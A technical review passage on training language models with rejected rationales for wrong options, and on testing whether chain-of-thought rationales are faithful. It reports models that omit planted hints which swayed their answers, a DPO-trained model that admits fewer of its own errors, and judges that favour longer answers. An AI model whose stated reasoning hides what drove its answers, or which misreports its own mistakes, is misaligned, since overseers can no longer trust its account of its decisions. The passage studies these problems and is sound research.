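*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends tracking the log-likelihoods of the chosen and rejected texts, preference accuracy on unseen pairs, and the KL divergence from the reference model, which measures how far the trained model's probability distribution is from the reference model's. These measurements, together with two further checks, can help distinguish the failures.

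| Quantity | Warning sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of chosen texts | Falls steadily while the loss improves | Likelihood displacement |
| The same, on training and validation questions | Rises in training but not in validation | Memorised wording, perhaps from repeated chosen texts |
| Log-probability of rejected texts | Starts far below the chosen texts, then drops quickly | Rejected texts that the model would never write |
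| Reward accuracy and margin | Accuracy is close to 100% very early, but answers don't improve | A shortcut such as tone or length |
| Change in log-probability of each token | Most of the change is in the last few tokens | Learning from the answer line |
| KL divergence from the reference model | Rises sharply | Too much training, or β too low |
| Sampled answers to validation questions | Repetition, missing rationales, or answers that contradict the reasoning | Squeezing, or learning from the answer line |

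The developer should measure log-probabilities per token as well as per text, because longer texts have lower totals. In case B, the chosen text's log-probability falls by five points over 60 tokens, or about 0.08 per token. If the loss is spread evenly, the model's wording changes only slightly. If one token accounts for nearly all of it, the developer should check which one. A fall at "cart" is more worrying than a fall at "wheel", because the model could replace "wheel" with "push".

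Reward accuracy on validation pairs cannot rule out a shortcut, because those pairs come from the same prompts as the training pairs and have the same quirks. A better test is to have the model answer the validation questions in its own words and compare its choices with the answer key. The checkpoint to keep is the one that scores highest on this test, even if a later one has a lower loss.

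## Whether the rejected rationales improve the model

Adding wrong rationales to training usually makes a model a few points more accurate than supervised fine-tuning on correct rationales alone. The reason is less clear, because some models trained only on answers were just as accurate, and few experiments used wrong rationales written to defend an assigned wrong answer.

### FRODO

*Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) follows most of the procedure with a system called FRODO, trained on four multiple-choice datasets. Three of them, StrategyQA, OpenBookQA and QASC, also appear in the PINTO experiments. The fourth, QuaRel, has two-option questions about how one quantity affects another.

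The correct rationales came from an early version of GPT-3.5. The researchers used only questions that it had answered correctly, so these rationales were in effect answer-blind. For the incorrect rationales, they gave a model the question, the correct answer and two worked examples, and asked for "counterfactual" steps that could lead to a different outcome. The prompt did not name a distractor. One of their example questions is whether members of the Green Party of England and Wales can vote in the USA, and the counterfactual rationale falsely states that the party was registered in the USA. A yes-or-no question has only one distractor that a counterfactual rationale could support, while a QASC question has seven. The researchers sampled two counterfactual rationales per question, so most QASC distractors had none.

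FRODO's DPO data includes a second type of rejected text, irrelevant facts about the correct answer. For the grapes question, this might be "Grocery carts usually have four wheels." The two types were equally common, so the results don't show which one helped.

Better rationales can raise accuracy only if the model uses them to choose its answer. Paul and colleagues tested this on twelve models by swapping rationales between questions. One question asks whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan. GPT-4 changed "Vulcan" to "Neptune", which changes the answer, and wrote a rationale for the new question. The model under test then had to answer the original question with the new rationale in front of it. The researchers call the resulting drop in accuracy the indirect effect:

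indirect effect = accuracy with the original rationale − accuracy with the swapped rationale

On 500 StrategyQA questions, the swap lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 40.0 points and ChatGPT's by 15.3. On 300 maths problems from GSM8K, GPT-4's accuracy fell by less than ChatGPT's, 21.0 points compared with 56.3. GPT-4 tended to treat the altered maths steps as mistakes and write correct ones, so a small indirect effect can also reflect a model's ability to correct faulty reasoning. The effect shrank as problems got longer. For Llama 3 70B, it fell from 66.9 points on two-step problems to 37.5 on six-step ones.

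To make answers depend more on the rationale, FRODO uses two models. The first writes a rationale and learns to do so through SFT followed by DPO. The second, called the reasoning module, reads the question and the rationale and gives the answer. It trains on a weighted sum of three losses:

answer loss = −log P(gold answer | question, correct rationale)

counterfactual loss = −log P(wrong answer | question, counterfactual rationale)

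margin loss = max(0, 1 − (h₁ − h₂))

h₁ is the module's raw score for the gold answer after the correct rationale, and h₂ is its raw score for the same answer after the counterfactual rationale. The published margin loss has a plus sign before the bracket, which would shrink the gap between h₁ and h₂ that the loss is meant to widen. If the module scores "grocery cart" at 3.0 after the cart rationale and 2.5 after the mouth rationale, the margin loss is 0.5. The loss is zero when the gap is at least 1.

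The counterfactual loss trains the module to answer "mouth" when it reads an argument for "mouth". The module therefore learns to follow even a wrong rationale, so the first model has to supply a correct one.

The table shows accuracy in percent when both models are T5-Large, which has 770 million parameters. The averages are calculated from the four scores.

| Training | StrategyQA | QuaRel | OpenBookQA | QASC | Average |
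|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT without rationales | 57.6 | 74.6 | 65.0 | 58.6 | 64.0 |
| SFT on correct rationales | 63.6 | 77.7 | 65.5 | 59.4 | 66.6 |
| FRODO without DPO | 66.2 | 82.2 | 68.1 | 62.4 | 69.7 |
| FRODO without the counterfactual loss | 65.2 | 82.1 | 66.4 | 60.1 | 68.5 |
| FRODO without the margin loss | 65.5 | 81.3 | 66.2 | 62.1 | 68.8 |
| FRODO | 68.4 | 83.4 | 70.2 | 64.2 | 71.6 |

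FRODO scored 5.0 points higher on average than SFT on correct rationales, but removing DPO lowered its score by only 1.8 points. Removing either of the other two training losses lowered it more. Wrong rationales therefore seem to have helped more as training data for the model that reads rationales than as rejected examples for the model that writes them.

The 1.8-point gain is encouraging because DPO helped on all four datasets, but each gain is small. OpenBookQA's test has 500 questions, so a score near 70% has a standard error of about two points, roughly the size of DPO's gain there. The rationales also changed little, and the differences could easily be due to chance. The researchers read 100 of them and judged 77% relevant after DPO and 74% after SFT on QuaRel, compared with 59% after DPO and 54% after SFT on OpenBookQA.

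The full system also improved larger models. Compared with SFT on correct rationales, it raised the average score by 9.3 points for T5-3B, 6.2 for Llama 2 7B and 3.7 for Mistral 7B. T5-3B reached 82.1% on StrategyQA, compared with 69.7% for GPT-3.5, which wrote the correct rationales T5-3B was trained on. The researchers removed DPO only from the T5-Large version, so DPO's share of the larger models' gains is unknown.

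They also measured what they call robustness, using the indirect effect with rationales written by GPT-4. For T5-3B, it rose from 32.2 to 39.9 points on StrategyQA and from 29.2 to 31.2 on QuaRel, and the counterfactual loss contributed most to the increase. The name is odd, because a bad argument can easily mislead a model with a high score.

FRODO transferred to new questions slightly better than SFT did. On StrategyQA, T5-3B scored 69.4% with FRODO and 67.6% with SFT after training on OpenBookQA, and 56.2% and 53.2% after training on QASC. Again, these comparisons test the whole system, not DPO alone.

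### Models trained as judges

A judge model that picks the better of two responses to a prompt is answering a multiple-choice question with two options, where human or AI preferences serve as the answer key. The judge can generate a rationale for either response, so one comparison can supply two rationales, one for the correct option and one for the wrong option.

In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write judgments without seeing the correct answer, then labelled each judgment correct or incorrect. They trained one judge with SFT on the correct judgments, another with DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect ones, and a third to name the better response without any reasoning. All three trained on UltraFeedback, which contains 61,000 comparisons of general chat responses. They were tested on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons and on RewardBench,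 a public benchmark for judges. Scores are percentages, and each judge that reasons takes a majority vote over 32 attempts.

| Training | UltraFeedback | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| None, with reasoning | 67.8 | 77.8 |
| SFT on correct judgments | 67.4 | 77.1 |
| SFT on labels, no reasoning | 73–74 | 78.9 |
| DPO on correct and incorrect judgments | 73.9 | 81.9 |

SFT on reasoning did not improve the judge, while DPO added about six points on UltraFeedback. The judge trained on labels did equally well there, so training on reasoning showed an advantage only on RewardBench, where the comparisons came from other sources.

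The pattern was clearer when the judges were trained on UltraInteract, a set of maths, code and logic problems. On held-out UltraInteract comparisons, the DPO judge scored 90.2% and the label-trained judge about 94%. On the reasoning questions in RewardBench, however, the DPO judge scored 87.2%, the untrained model 76.6% and the label-trained judge 70.8%. DPO slightly lowered the score outside reasoning, from 78.0% for the untrained model to 75.0%.

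Mahan and colleagues also tried SFT on answer-conditioned judgments. This version matched DPO on held-out comparisons from both training sets, but did worse than the untrained model on RewardBench. They suspect, but did not test, that the judgments were too unlike what the judge would write on its own, so it could imitate them on familiar questions but not on new ones. Anyone who uses answer-conditioned rationales as SFT targets and tests only on the dataset used for training could miss this kind of failure.

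#### Getting a judgment for each side

Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*, came closer to writing a rationale for every option. Their judge, Con-J, starts from Qwen2-7B-Instruct. For each comparison, the model first writes eight judgments without a hint, which yield up to four pairs of correct and incorrect judgments, or none if all eight favour the same response. The researchers therefore also prompt the model twice with a hint, first with "Given that answer 1 is better than answer 2, please provide the rationale" and then with the numbers swapped. This adds one pair for every comparison, in which both judgments are answer-conditioned.

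They trained separate judges on about 120,000 comparisons in creative writing, 50,000 in maths and 50,000 in code. The training loss was DPO plus a very small SFT term on the chosen judgment, with no separate SFT stage. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each version picked the response that people preferred.

| Training | Creative writing | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
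| SFT on correct judgments | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| Con-J without hints | 61.3 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| Con-J without rationales | 72.6 | 84.1 | 71.0 |
| Con-J without the SFT term | 72.2 | 81.3 | 70.3 |
| Con-J | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |

Here too, SFT barely helped. Ye and colleagues think this is because correct judgments on different questions look alike. "Answer 1 has logical errors, so the better answer is 2" is right for some pairs of responses and wrong for others, and a model can imitate the sentence without learning when it applies. A rejected judgment of the same pair shows the model when not to write that sentence.

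The version without rationales, trained with DPO on bare verdicts such as "1" over "2", was as accurate as the full system. The rationales therefore added no measurable accuracy in this experiment. Ye and colleagues suggest that many of the responses already contained step-by-step reasoning, so the judge had less need to write its own. The grapes question contains no such reasoning, so a rationale might help more there.

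Rationales made the judge less dependent on superficial cues. In one test, the researchers lengthened every preferred maths answer in the training data by adding a rephrased copy of it. On normal test questions where the better answer was not the longer one, the judge with rationales was right 58.7% of the time, compared with 47.1% for the judge without them. Where the better answer was longer, the judge without rationales did better, at 83.0% to 68.0%, because it had learned to favour longer answers.

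A smaller experiment suggests that the quality of the reasoning also matters. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the chosen rationales in a sample of the maths data, then trained one judge on 3,181 pairs with top-rated rationales and another on 3,181 pairs with weaker ones. The first scored 67.6% and the second 64.3%. But the two sets contained different questions, and the questions with good rationales may simply have been better training examples.

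Adding hints raised accuracy by 11.1 points in creative writing, 7.6 in maths and 1.9 in code. The hints also supplied training pairs for comparisons where all eight judgments made without hints agreed. The version without hints therefore had less data and probably lacked many of the comparisons that the model consistently got wrong. The gain could have come from covering those comparisons rather than from using assigned arguments instead of sampled ones.

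### Different sources of wrong reasoning

#### Corrupted numbers and weaker models

Some researchers produce incorrect reasoning without requesting an argument for a wrong answer. *PORT* (Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid, 2024) splits the written solutions to 7,473 GSM8K training problems into 34,197 steps. In each pair, the chosen text is the correct next step. The rejected text is either a next step written by a weaker model or the correct step with every digit replaced at random, so that "3 bags cost 36 dollars" might become "8 bags cost 05 dollars".

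The table gives accuracy in percent for Falcon2-11B. The test sets have 1,319 questions for GSM8K, 254 for AQuA (five-option algebra questions), and 1,172 for ARC-Challenge.

| Training | GSM8K | AQuA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 31.5 | 76.1 |
| SFT on correct steps | 55.4 | 30.7 | 75.6 |
| SFT, then DPO with corrupted digits | 58.9 | 35.0 | 76.0 |
| SFT, then DPO with steps from Gemma 2B | 53.7 | 29.9 | 75.9 |
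| SFT, then DPO with steps from Llama 7B | 56.1 | 30.7 | 77.1 |
| SFT, then DPO with both digits and Llama steps | 56.6 | 32.7 | 77.5 |

Training with corrupted digits in the rejected steps beat SFT by 3.5 points on GSM8K, and using three corrupted copies of each step raised the gain to 3.9. The paper's headline figure, an 8.47% increase, is relative to the untrained model's score. The standard error of a single score is about 1.4 points on GSM8K and 3 on AQuA, so the GSM8K gain is probably real but the AQuA gain is uncertain. When the researchers trained on AQuA itself, the corrupted-digit method scored 37.4% and SFT scored 31.5%.

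Random digits did better than steps from another language model, which is surprising because no competent model would write "8 bags cost 05 dollars". The weaker models' steps were sometimes correct, so Lahlou and colleagues corrupted the digits in those steps as well. Both kinds of step therefore contain random numbers and differ mainly in whether the surrounding words match the correct step, so the comparison is not between realistic and artificial mistakes.

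When the words do match, the two texts differ only in the altered digits. This may focus training on the calculation, much as EDIT's second stage focuses it on key words. DPO collapsed on EDIT's near-copies but not on the rationales with altered digits, which is further evidence that overlap alone doesn't cause a collapse. The approach is hard to apply to everyday questions. The grapes question, for example, has no digits to corrupt, and changing "cart" to "mouth" in a sound rationale would produce nonsense.

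#### The model's own mistakes

Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026), in *Forward versus Backward*, used the model's own wrong solutions. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct tried 2,000 GSM8K training problems up to five times each, until it had both a right and a wrong solution. The researchers gave pairs with real wrong solutions 1.2 times the usual weight, which implies that some pairs contained synthetic ones. After one pass of DPO, accuracy rose from 83.1% to 86.6%.

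They tested both versions on 350 of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems. The standard error of a score is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The trained model solved 303 of the 350 problems and the original solved 291. The standard error is 2.0 points for the original model's score (p = 0.831, n = 350) and 1.8 for the trained model's. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points. The 3.5-point gain therefore has a 95% confidence interval from about −1.8 to 8.8, so it could be due to chance.

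Both versions presumably answered the same problems, so a paired comparison would be more precise. It counts only the problems that one version solved and the other didn't. A net gain of 12 would be statistically significant if there were fewer than about 38 such problems. The models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.7, which alone would change some answers between runs.

The comparison also has no SFT baseline, so it doesn't show whether training on the correct solutions alone would have given the same gain. A developer needs to know this to decide whether to add DPO.

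However, the trained model marked a smaller share of its own errors as wrong than the original model did. After each solution, the researchers asked the model to check its answer and reply PASS or FAIL. The original model replied FAIL for 40 of its 59 errors (67.8%), and the trained model for 21 of its 47 (44.7%). This drop of 23.1 points has a standard error of about 9.5 points, so it is unlikely to be chance, although its size is uncertain.

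Part of the drop could be because DPO mainly fixed errors that the model could already recognise, leaving ones that were harder to spot. But even if the model had acknowledged all 12 of the errors that DPO removed, this effect alone would have left it acknowledging 28 of the remaining 47, or 60%. Nikazad and Ramanujan think preference training makes the model more confident in whatever it writes. Even a version trained to prefer correct checks over incorrect ones acknowledged a similar share of its errors, 46.3%. It did reject fewer correct answers, with its false alarm rate falling from 13.4% to 4.3%.

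A developer who uses rationales for wrong options should run the same check, because training a model to prefer one argument over another could plausibly make it defend its answers more firmly, including the wrong ones.

#### Deliberately careless reasoning

Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, don't use rejected texts at all. The model solves a maths problem, then writes an instruction that would make it reason badly on that problem, for example by acting as a careless reasoner. A frozen copy of the model computes the probability of each token in the solution twice, once with the bad instruction and once without it. Training then penalises the tokens that the instruction makes more likely:

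gate = max(0, P(token | problem, bad instruction) − P(token | problem))

penalty = gate ÷ (2 − P(token | problem) under the model in training)

Suppose the model wrote "clearly", which has a probability of 0.30 with the bad instruction and 0.10 without it. The gate is 0.20, and if the model in training gives the word a probability of 0.10, the penalty is about 0.11. A comma with the same probability in both cases has a gate of zero and no penalty. This avoids a problem with DPO, which lowers the probability of every word in a rejected rationale, including the true ones. A second term in the loss keeps the model close to the frozen copy.

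Across seven maths tests, average accuracy rose by 2.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 7.5 for the 4B model (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 9.5) and 6.0 for the 8B model. For comparison, Pei and colleagues trained the same models to imitate a copy that could see the correct solution, which raised accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.1 points. This fits earlier evidence that answer-conditioned reasoning makes a poor target in maths.

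The content of the bad instruction mattered less than one would expect. On four of the tests, the 4B model gained an average of 7.3 points with an instruction written from the question alone and 7.8 with one that also drew on the model's current solution. Replacing the instruction with irrelevant Wikipedia articles worked nearly as well. If moving away from the model's behavior with irrelevant text helps about as much as moving away from its behavior with a bad instruction, the benefit may not come from learning about particular mistakes.

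The gains may come partly from the trained model checking its work more. It used words such as "Wait" 7.5 times per response, up from 3.6. The researchers didn't compare their method with DPO on sampled mistakes, so the gains can't show whether rationales for incorrect choices make better rejected examples than sampled mistakes do.

#### Assigned arguments or sampled mistakes

None of these experiments cleanly compares arguments written for each wrong choice with the model's own mistakes. Con-J's hints came with extra data, and FRODO mixed counterfactual rationales with irrelevant facts. CREST and Iterative RPO, where DPO also raised accuracy on multiple-choice science questions, used only sampled rationales. EDIT compared the two origins and found almost no difference, but it did not use DPO.

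The best evidence for rejected rationales in general therefore comes mostly from mistakes models made without being told which answer to defend. It is an open question whether rationales written to defend an assigned wrong answer work as well, particularly when the model would never choose that answer itself.

### What a fair test needs

A developer can answer the question with six training runs on the same questions and the same starting model.

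| Run | Training | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | SFT on answer labels | The model could learn as much without rationales |
| 2 | Run 1, then DPO on bare answers, with the gold answer chosen over a distractor | The contrast between answers is enough |
| 3 | SFT on correct-option rationales, continued for as many updates as DPO would take | The gain comes from more training |
| 4 | SFT, then DPO against the model's own wrong attempts | Assigned arguments are unnecessary |
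| 5 | SFT, then DPO against wrong-option rationales taken from other questions | Any bad text would do |
| 6 | SFT, then DPO against assigned wrong-option rationales | (the method being tested) |

Run 2 is modeled on the version of Con-J without rationales, and run 5 is based on the Wikipedia result. In run 5, for example, a rationale about fountain pens would be the rejected text for the grapes question. If run 6 doesn't beat run 5, the model has learned little from the specific arguments in the rejected rationales.

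Run 4 should get as much computation as run 6, counting the texts that the developer discards. Five assigned rationales per question take about as much computation as five free attempts of the same length. But if a model is right 80% of the time on every question, five attempts will include a mistake for only 67% of questions, and the real share will be lower because models tend to fail the same questions repeatedly. Any advantage for run 6 would then come partly from having more pairs. A developer can still use this comparison to choose a method. A second comparison, limited to questions where both methods supply a pair and using one pair from each, would help explain the result by showing whether the arguments themselves are better.

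The test set has to be large enough to detect gains of one or two points. On the 1,221 questions in CommonsenseQA's development set, a score of 80% has a standard error of 1.1 points. If two models differ in correctness on 10% of the questions, a paired comparison can detect a difference of about 1.8 points, which is DPO's average contribution to FRODO. Detecting smaller effects requires more questions or several datasets. Each model setup should also be trained with at least three random seeds, because results vary between training runs.

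To test whether the model has learned the positions of the options, the developer should shuffle the options in the training data and then ask each test question with its options in several orders. The rationales have to refer to options by their text, since one that argues for "option B" becomes wrong when that option moves. When Ye and colleagues reversed the order of the two responses, Con-J's accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points.

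At least one test should come from a dataset not used in training. In the experiments by Mahan and colleagues, the label-trained judge and the DPO judge looked equally good on UltraFeedback and differed only on RewardBench. A model trained on CommonsenseQA could also be tested on OpenBookQA or ARC.

#### Removing the question

The last control is to delete the question and show the model only the options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested twelve models this way on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test. All the models scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, where most questions have four options and guessing gives about 25%.

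In CommonsenseQA, the two distractors that workers added to each question are never the gold answer, so a model might learn to recognise them by their style, without using the question. Training on rejected rationales for these options adds up to two examples per question from which it could learn this shortcut.

Suppose DPO raises accuracy from 78% to 82% with the question and from 40% to 44% without it. Much of the gain may come from cues in the options. If accuracy without the question stays at 40%, the improvement more likely depends on understanding the question. In a small experiment with Qwen2.5 3B, Balepur and colleagues compared training on labels with using reinforcement learning to train the model to reason. The advantage of reinforcement learning was larger with the question than without it.

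A model that scores well without seeing the question isn't always exploiting shallow cues. The researchers read 180 rationales that three models wrote after seeing only the answer options of ARC questions. In some, the model did use such cues, for example by choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but in more of them it recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to guess the missing question. When a model guessed a question and chose the right answer, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong answer. A person who sees only the options "mouth, grocery cart, super market, fruit basket, fruit market" could also guess that the question is about buying fruit.

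The developer therefore has to read some of the rationales as well as compare the scores. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, with the options car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle. If a trained model's rationales often rely on finding the odd one out, the developer should rewrite the options before concluding anything about DPO.

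## Whether the rationales are faithful

When a model is told which answer option to justify, its rationale doesn't explain a choice the model made, but it may still be good training material. After training, researchers can test whether the model's answers depend on the rationales it writes. These tests measure different things and often give conflicting results.

### Rationales written for an assigned option

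When the prompt contains "Assigned option: mouth", the rationale argues for "mouth" only because the developer typed that word. A faithful explanation would have to mention the assignment, but the prompt forbids mentioning it.

The same is true of the gold answer. Suppose a model would have chosen "grocery cart" anyway, and its assigned rationale mentions unpaid goods and the till. Those facts may well have led it to the cart. But the model could have written an equally fluent rationale for a fruit basket if the prompt had named that option, so the text shows which option the developer assigned, not how the model would have chosen.

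This ability also makes a model's rationales for its own choices less informative. Suppose a reader wants to know whether a model picked the grocery cart by using facts about shops or by associating "grocery" with "checking out". If the model writes a fluent argument about tills 95% of the time in both cases, reading that argument doesn't help the reader tell which one happened.

A rationale can contain true and useful knowledge without explaining anyone's decision. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) put rationales for gold answers into worked examples in a prompt and measured how well four models answered new questions. On CommonsenseQA questions, the models averaged 79.9% with rationales by GPT-4o-mini, 79.1% with no rationales and 75.3% with rationales they wrote themselves. On a test of true-or-false logical expressions, the averages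 were 90.0%, 67.1% and 87.7%, respectively. The models that wrote these rationales had been given the answers. The rationales didn't explain any decision by the model reading them, but they often helped it answer new questions.

Part of the benefit may come from the format. When the researchers shuffled human-written rationales among the CommonsenseQA examples, so that each question had another question's rationale, accuracy barely changed, but shuffling GPT-4o-mini's rationales lowered accuracy by 12.4 points. The experiment involved no training, so it is only indirect evidence for using such rationales as SFT targets.

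### Predicting the answer from the rationale

Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), the measure on which PINTO scored well, is based on the idea that a good explanation helps an observer predict a model's behaviour. As the observer, Hase and colleagues trained a copy of T5-Base to predict another model's answers, including its mistakes. It predicts each answer three times, once from the question alone, once from the rationale alone and once from both.

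The adjustment deals with rationales that just state the answer, which make the model's choice predictable without explaining it. If the observer can predict the answer from the rationale alone, the rationale counts as leaking. The score gives the leaking and non-leaking groups equal weight:

gain = accuracy with question and rationale − accuracy with question alone

LAS = ½ × (gain for leaking rationales + gain for non-leaking rationales)

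Here is an invented example with 100 rationales.

| Group | Rationales | Correct from question alone | Correct from both | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60 (75%) | 76 (95%) | 20 |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 12 (60%) | 10 (50%) | −10 |

The LAS score is (20 − 10) ÷ 2 = 5. Without the adjustment, the gain would be 14 points, because the observer's accuracy rises from 72% to 86%. Most of that gain comes from rationales that reveal the answer, and the others mislead the observer.

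The adjustment made a large difference on CommonsenseQA. One model wrote a rationale after choosing its answer, and the observer predicted 92.3% of its answers from the question and rationale. With human explanations, the figure was 90.1%. But the model's rationales had an LAS score of −1.3, compared with 14.7 for the human explanations.

The system that writes a rationale for every option produced the best model-written rationales, which scored 10.3. A similar system that writes a single rationale without being given an option scored 3.8. Rationales written for a given option can therefore be informative about a decision if a second model reads them before making it. A model trained with SFT and DPO answers without a second model, so it does not automatically get this benefit.

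A rationale can score well on LAS because it predicts the answer, even if it didn't influence that answer. For example, a model might choose the cart by word association and then write a consistent argument about tills. The score also depends on the observer. When three of the researchers took T5's place as observer for 600 examples, their scores for individual rationales correlated only moderately with T5's (0.29).

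Developers who use LAS on a model trained with this method should first delete the sentence that states the answer from each rationale. Otherwise, nearly every rationale will leak the answer. If only 61 of 1,221 rationales don't leak it, those 61 determine half the score.

Asking people to rate the rationales is not a good substitute. In the same study, crowd workers gave higher ratings to rationales that revealed the answer, but not to rationales with higher LAS scores.

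### Changing the rationale

A more direct test is to change the rationale and see whether the answer changes. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses four such tests, which build on 2023 work by Lanham and colleagues. The table shows them applied to the grocery cart rationale.

| Test | Change | Expected effect if the answer depends on the rationale |
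|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut the text after "Checking out means paying at the till." | The answer becomes less probable |
| Adding a mistake | Change a step to "Shoppers put unpaid goods in a fruit basket", then let the model continue | The answer becomes less probable |
| Filler | Replace the whole text with "..." | The answer becomes less probable |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the opening without changing its meaning, then let the model continue | The answer's probability stays the same |

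The score is the original answer's probability before the change minus its probability afterwards. If the probability of "grocery cart" falls from 90% to 35%, the score is 0.55. For paraphrasing, the best score is zero.

A low score on the other three tests doesn't prove that a rationale is unfaithful. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, point out that deleting a fact from the text doesn't delete it from the model, which can still use it to answer. The problem is worst on easy questions. Most models can answer the grapes question without writing anything, so cutting the rationale will have little effect on their answers even if it describes their reasoning accurately.

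A high score can also mislead, because a model may follow whatever text it is given, as FRODO's reading module learned to do.

#### Rewriting the rationale to support another option

Dhaini and colleagues tested whether rationales were faithful by having the model rewrite them. In one of their two measures, the model edits its rationale as little as possible so that it supports a different option. The model then receives the original question and the edited rationale in a new session. If it chooses the new option, the original rationale counts as faithful.

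For example, the model might change "Shoppers wheel unpaid goods to the till in a cart" to "Shoppers carry unpaid goods to the till in a fruit basket". If it then answers "fruit basket", the cart rationale passes. This shows only that the model's answer follows the text it reads, so a model that could argue for every option and always gave the answer argued for would get a perfect score.

The second measure averages three scores. The first comes from a similar rewriting test, in which the prompt instructs the model to answer "based on the explanation", so the model is also following instructions when it follows the text. The second is the share of questions generated from the rationale that can be answered from it. The third is based on whether the model detects that it lacks information after the researchers remove the words it had identified as important.

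The two measures differed on 50.4% of the rationales. Some of the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers converted the second measure into a yes-or-no label. They meant to label the top quarter of rationales as faithful, but many more must have received that label because of ties at the cut-off. For Mistral 7B on GSM8K, 158 of 250 rationales were faithful by the second measure and unfaithful by the first.

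The researchers also tested whether faithful rationales make better worked examples. Across the six datasets, choosing a model's most faithful rationales instead of random ones raised accuracy by about one point with either measure, and choosing the least faithful lowered it by about four. On CommonsenseQA, however, the rationales that scored lowest on the first measure raised accuracy by 4.6 points, while those that scored highest raised it by 2.2. A high faithfulness score is therefore not a reliable way to pick useful rationales for this dataset.

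### Planting a hint

Hint experiments test whether a model mentions something that is known to have affected its answer. Turpin and colleagues used them in 2023, and Chen and colleagues applied them to reasoning models in 2025. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The model answers a question and writes a rationale.
2. The researchers add a hint for a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is fruit basket."
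3. The model answers again. The researchers keep only the cases where it switches to the hinted option.
4. A person or another model checks whether the new rationale mentions the hint. If it doesn't, the test labels it unfaithful.

Zaman and Srivastava used three kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, the answer hidden in metadata, and black squares marking one option. They tested three models with three to eight billion parameters, and in every test at least 80% of the rationales did not mention the hint.

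Newer reasoning models acknowledge hints more often, but the rates vary widely. In *Lie to Me* (2026), twelve models mentioned the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where it influenced their answer. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Qwen3.5-27B, which false arguments often misled in Ni's experiments, mentioned the hint 68.3% of the time.

The measured rate depends on how the researchers check for a mention. The rates above come from a Claude Sonnet model acting as judge. A second procedure gave a higher rate for GPT-OSS-120B (94.7% instead of 84.9%) and a lower one for OLMo-3.1-32B-Think (71.9% instead of 81.0%). Comparisons before and after training therefore need to use the same judge and instructions.

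#### Leaving out a hint

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a rationale may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because a short text can't list everything that influenced an answer. To test this, they sampled many responses to each question that contained a hint. Gemma 3 4B had nearly a 90% chance of mentioning the professor hint at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two small models stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference for the metadata and black-square hints, so incompleteness explains some omissions much better than others.

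They also measured whether the hint affected the answer through the rationale. They took the rationale that the model wrote with the hint present and placed it after the original question, without the hint:

indirect effect = P(hinted option | original question, rationale written with the hint) − P(hinted option | original question, original rationale)

Suppose "fruit basket" has a probability of 5% with the original rationale and 40% with the one written after the hint. The indirect effect is then 35 percentage points, even if the new rationale never mentions the professor. To measure the direct effect, the researchers added the hint to the question but kept the original rationale. With the professor hint, all three small models had a positive indirect effect on every dataset, so their rationales influenced the answers.

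This is good evidence that a rationale can affect the answer without mentioning the hint, but it doesn't show that the rationale is an accurate account of the model's reasoning. A reader of the fruit basket argument still wouldn't know that the professor's opinion had prompted it, which a developer supervising the model would want to know. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) reports some rationales that affected the answer while misdescribing the model's reasoning, and others that acknowledged the hint without affecting the answer.

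One weakness of Zaman and Srivastava's evidence is that their judge missed most mentions of the hint, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31% against human labels. Their comparisons with other faithfulness tests gave similar results when limited to rationales that contained none of the hint's wording.

Hint experiments also test only for influences that researchers plant. A model's rationales might mention every planted hint, such as a professor's opinion, and still omit the word association that led the model to choose the grocery cart.

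### Removing a step from the model's weights

The method from Tutek and colleagues changes the model instead of the text. It tests whether the knowledge in a written step also contributes to the answer the model gives without writing a rationale:

1. The model answers the question once with a rationale and once without. The researchers keep only the questions where both answers agree.
2. They split the rationale into sentences.
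3. For one sentence at a time, they train a copy of the model to make the main content words less probable. An extra term in the loss keeps the model's behaviour on steps from other rationales close to the original.
4. The altered model answers the question without writing a rationale.
5. If removing any sentence changes the answer, the rationale counts as faithful.

A second score measures the importance of each sentence:

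importance = P(original answer | original model) − P(original answer | altered model)

If making the model forget that shoppers wheel unpaid goods to the till lowers the probability of "grocery cart" from 90% to 30%, the sentence stating that fact has an importance of 0.60. To check for wider damage, the researchers also tested the altered models on 20 other questions from the same dataset. On average, the models gave the same answers as before to at least 94.8% of them, and their general knowledge scores barely changed.

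The table shows the percentage of rationales that counted as faithful under this method and under the test that adds a mistake to the text.

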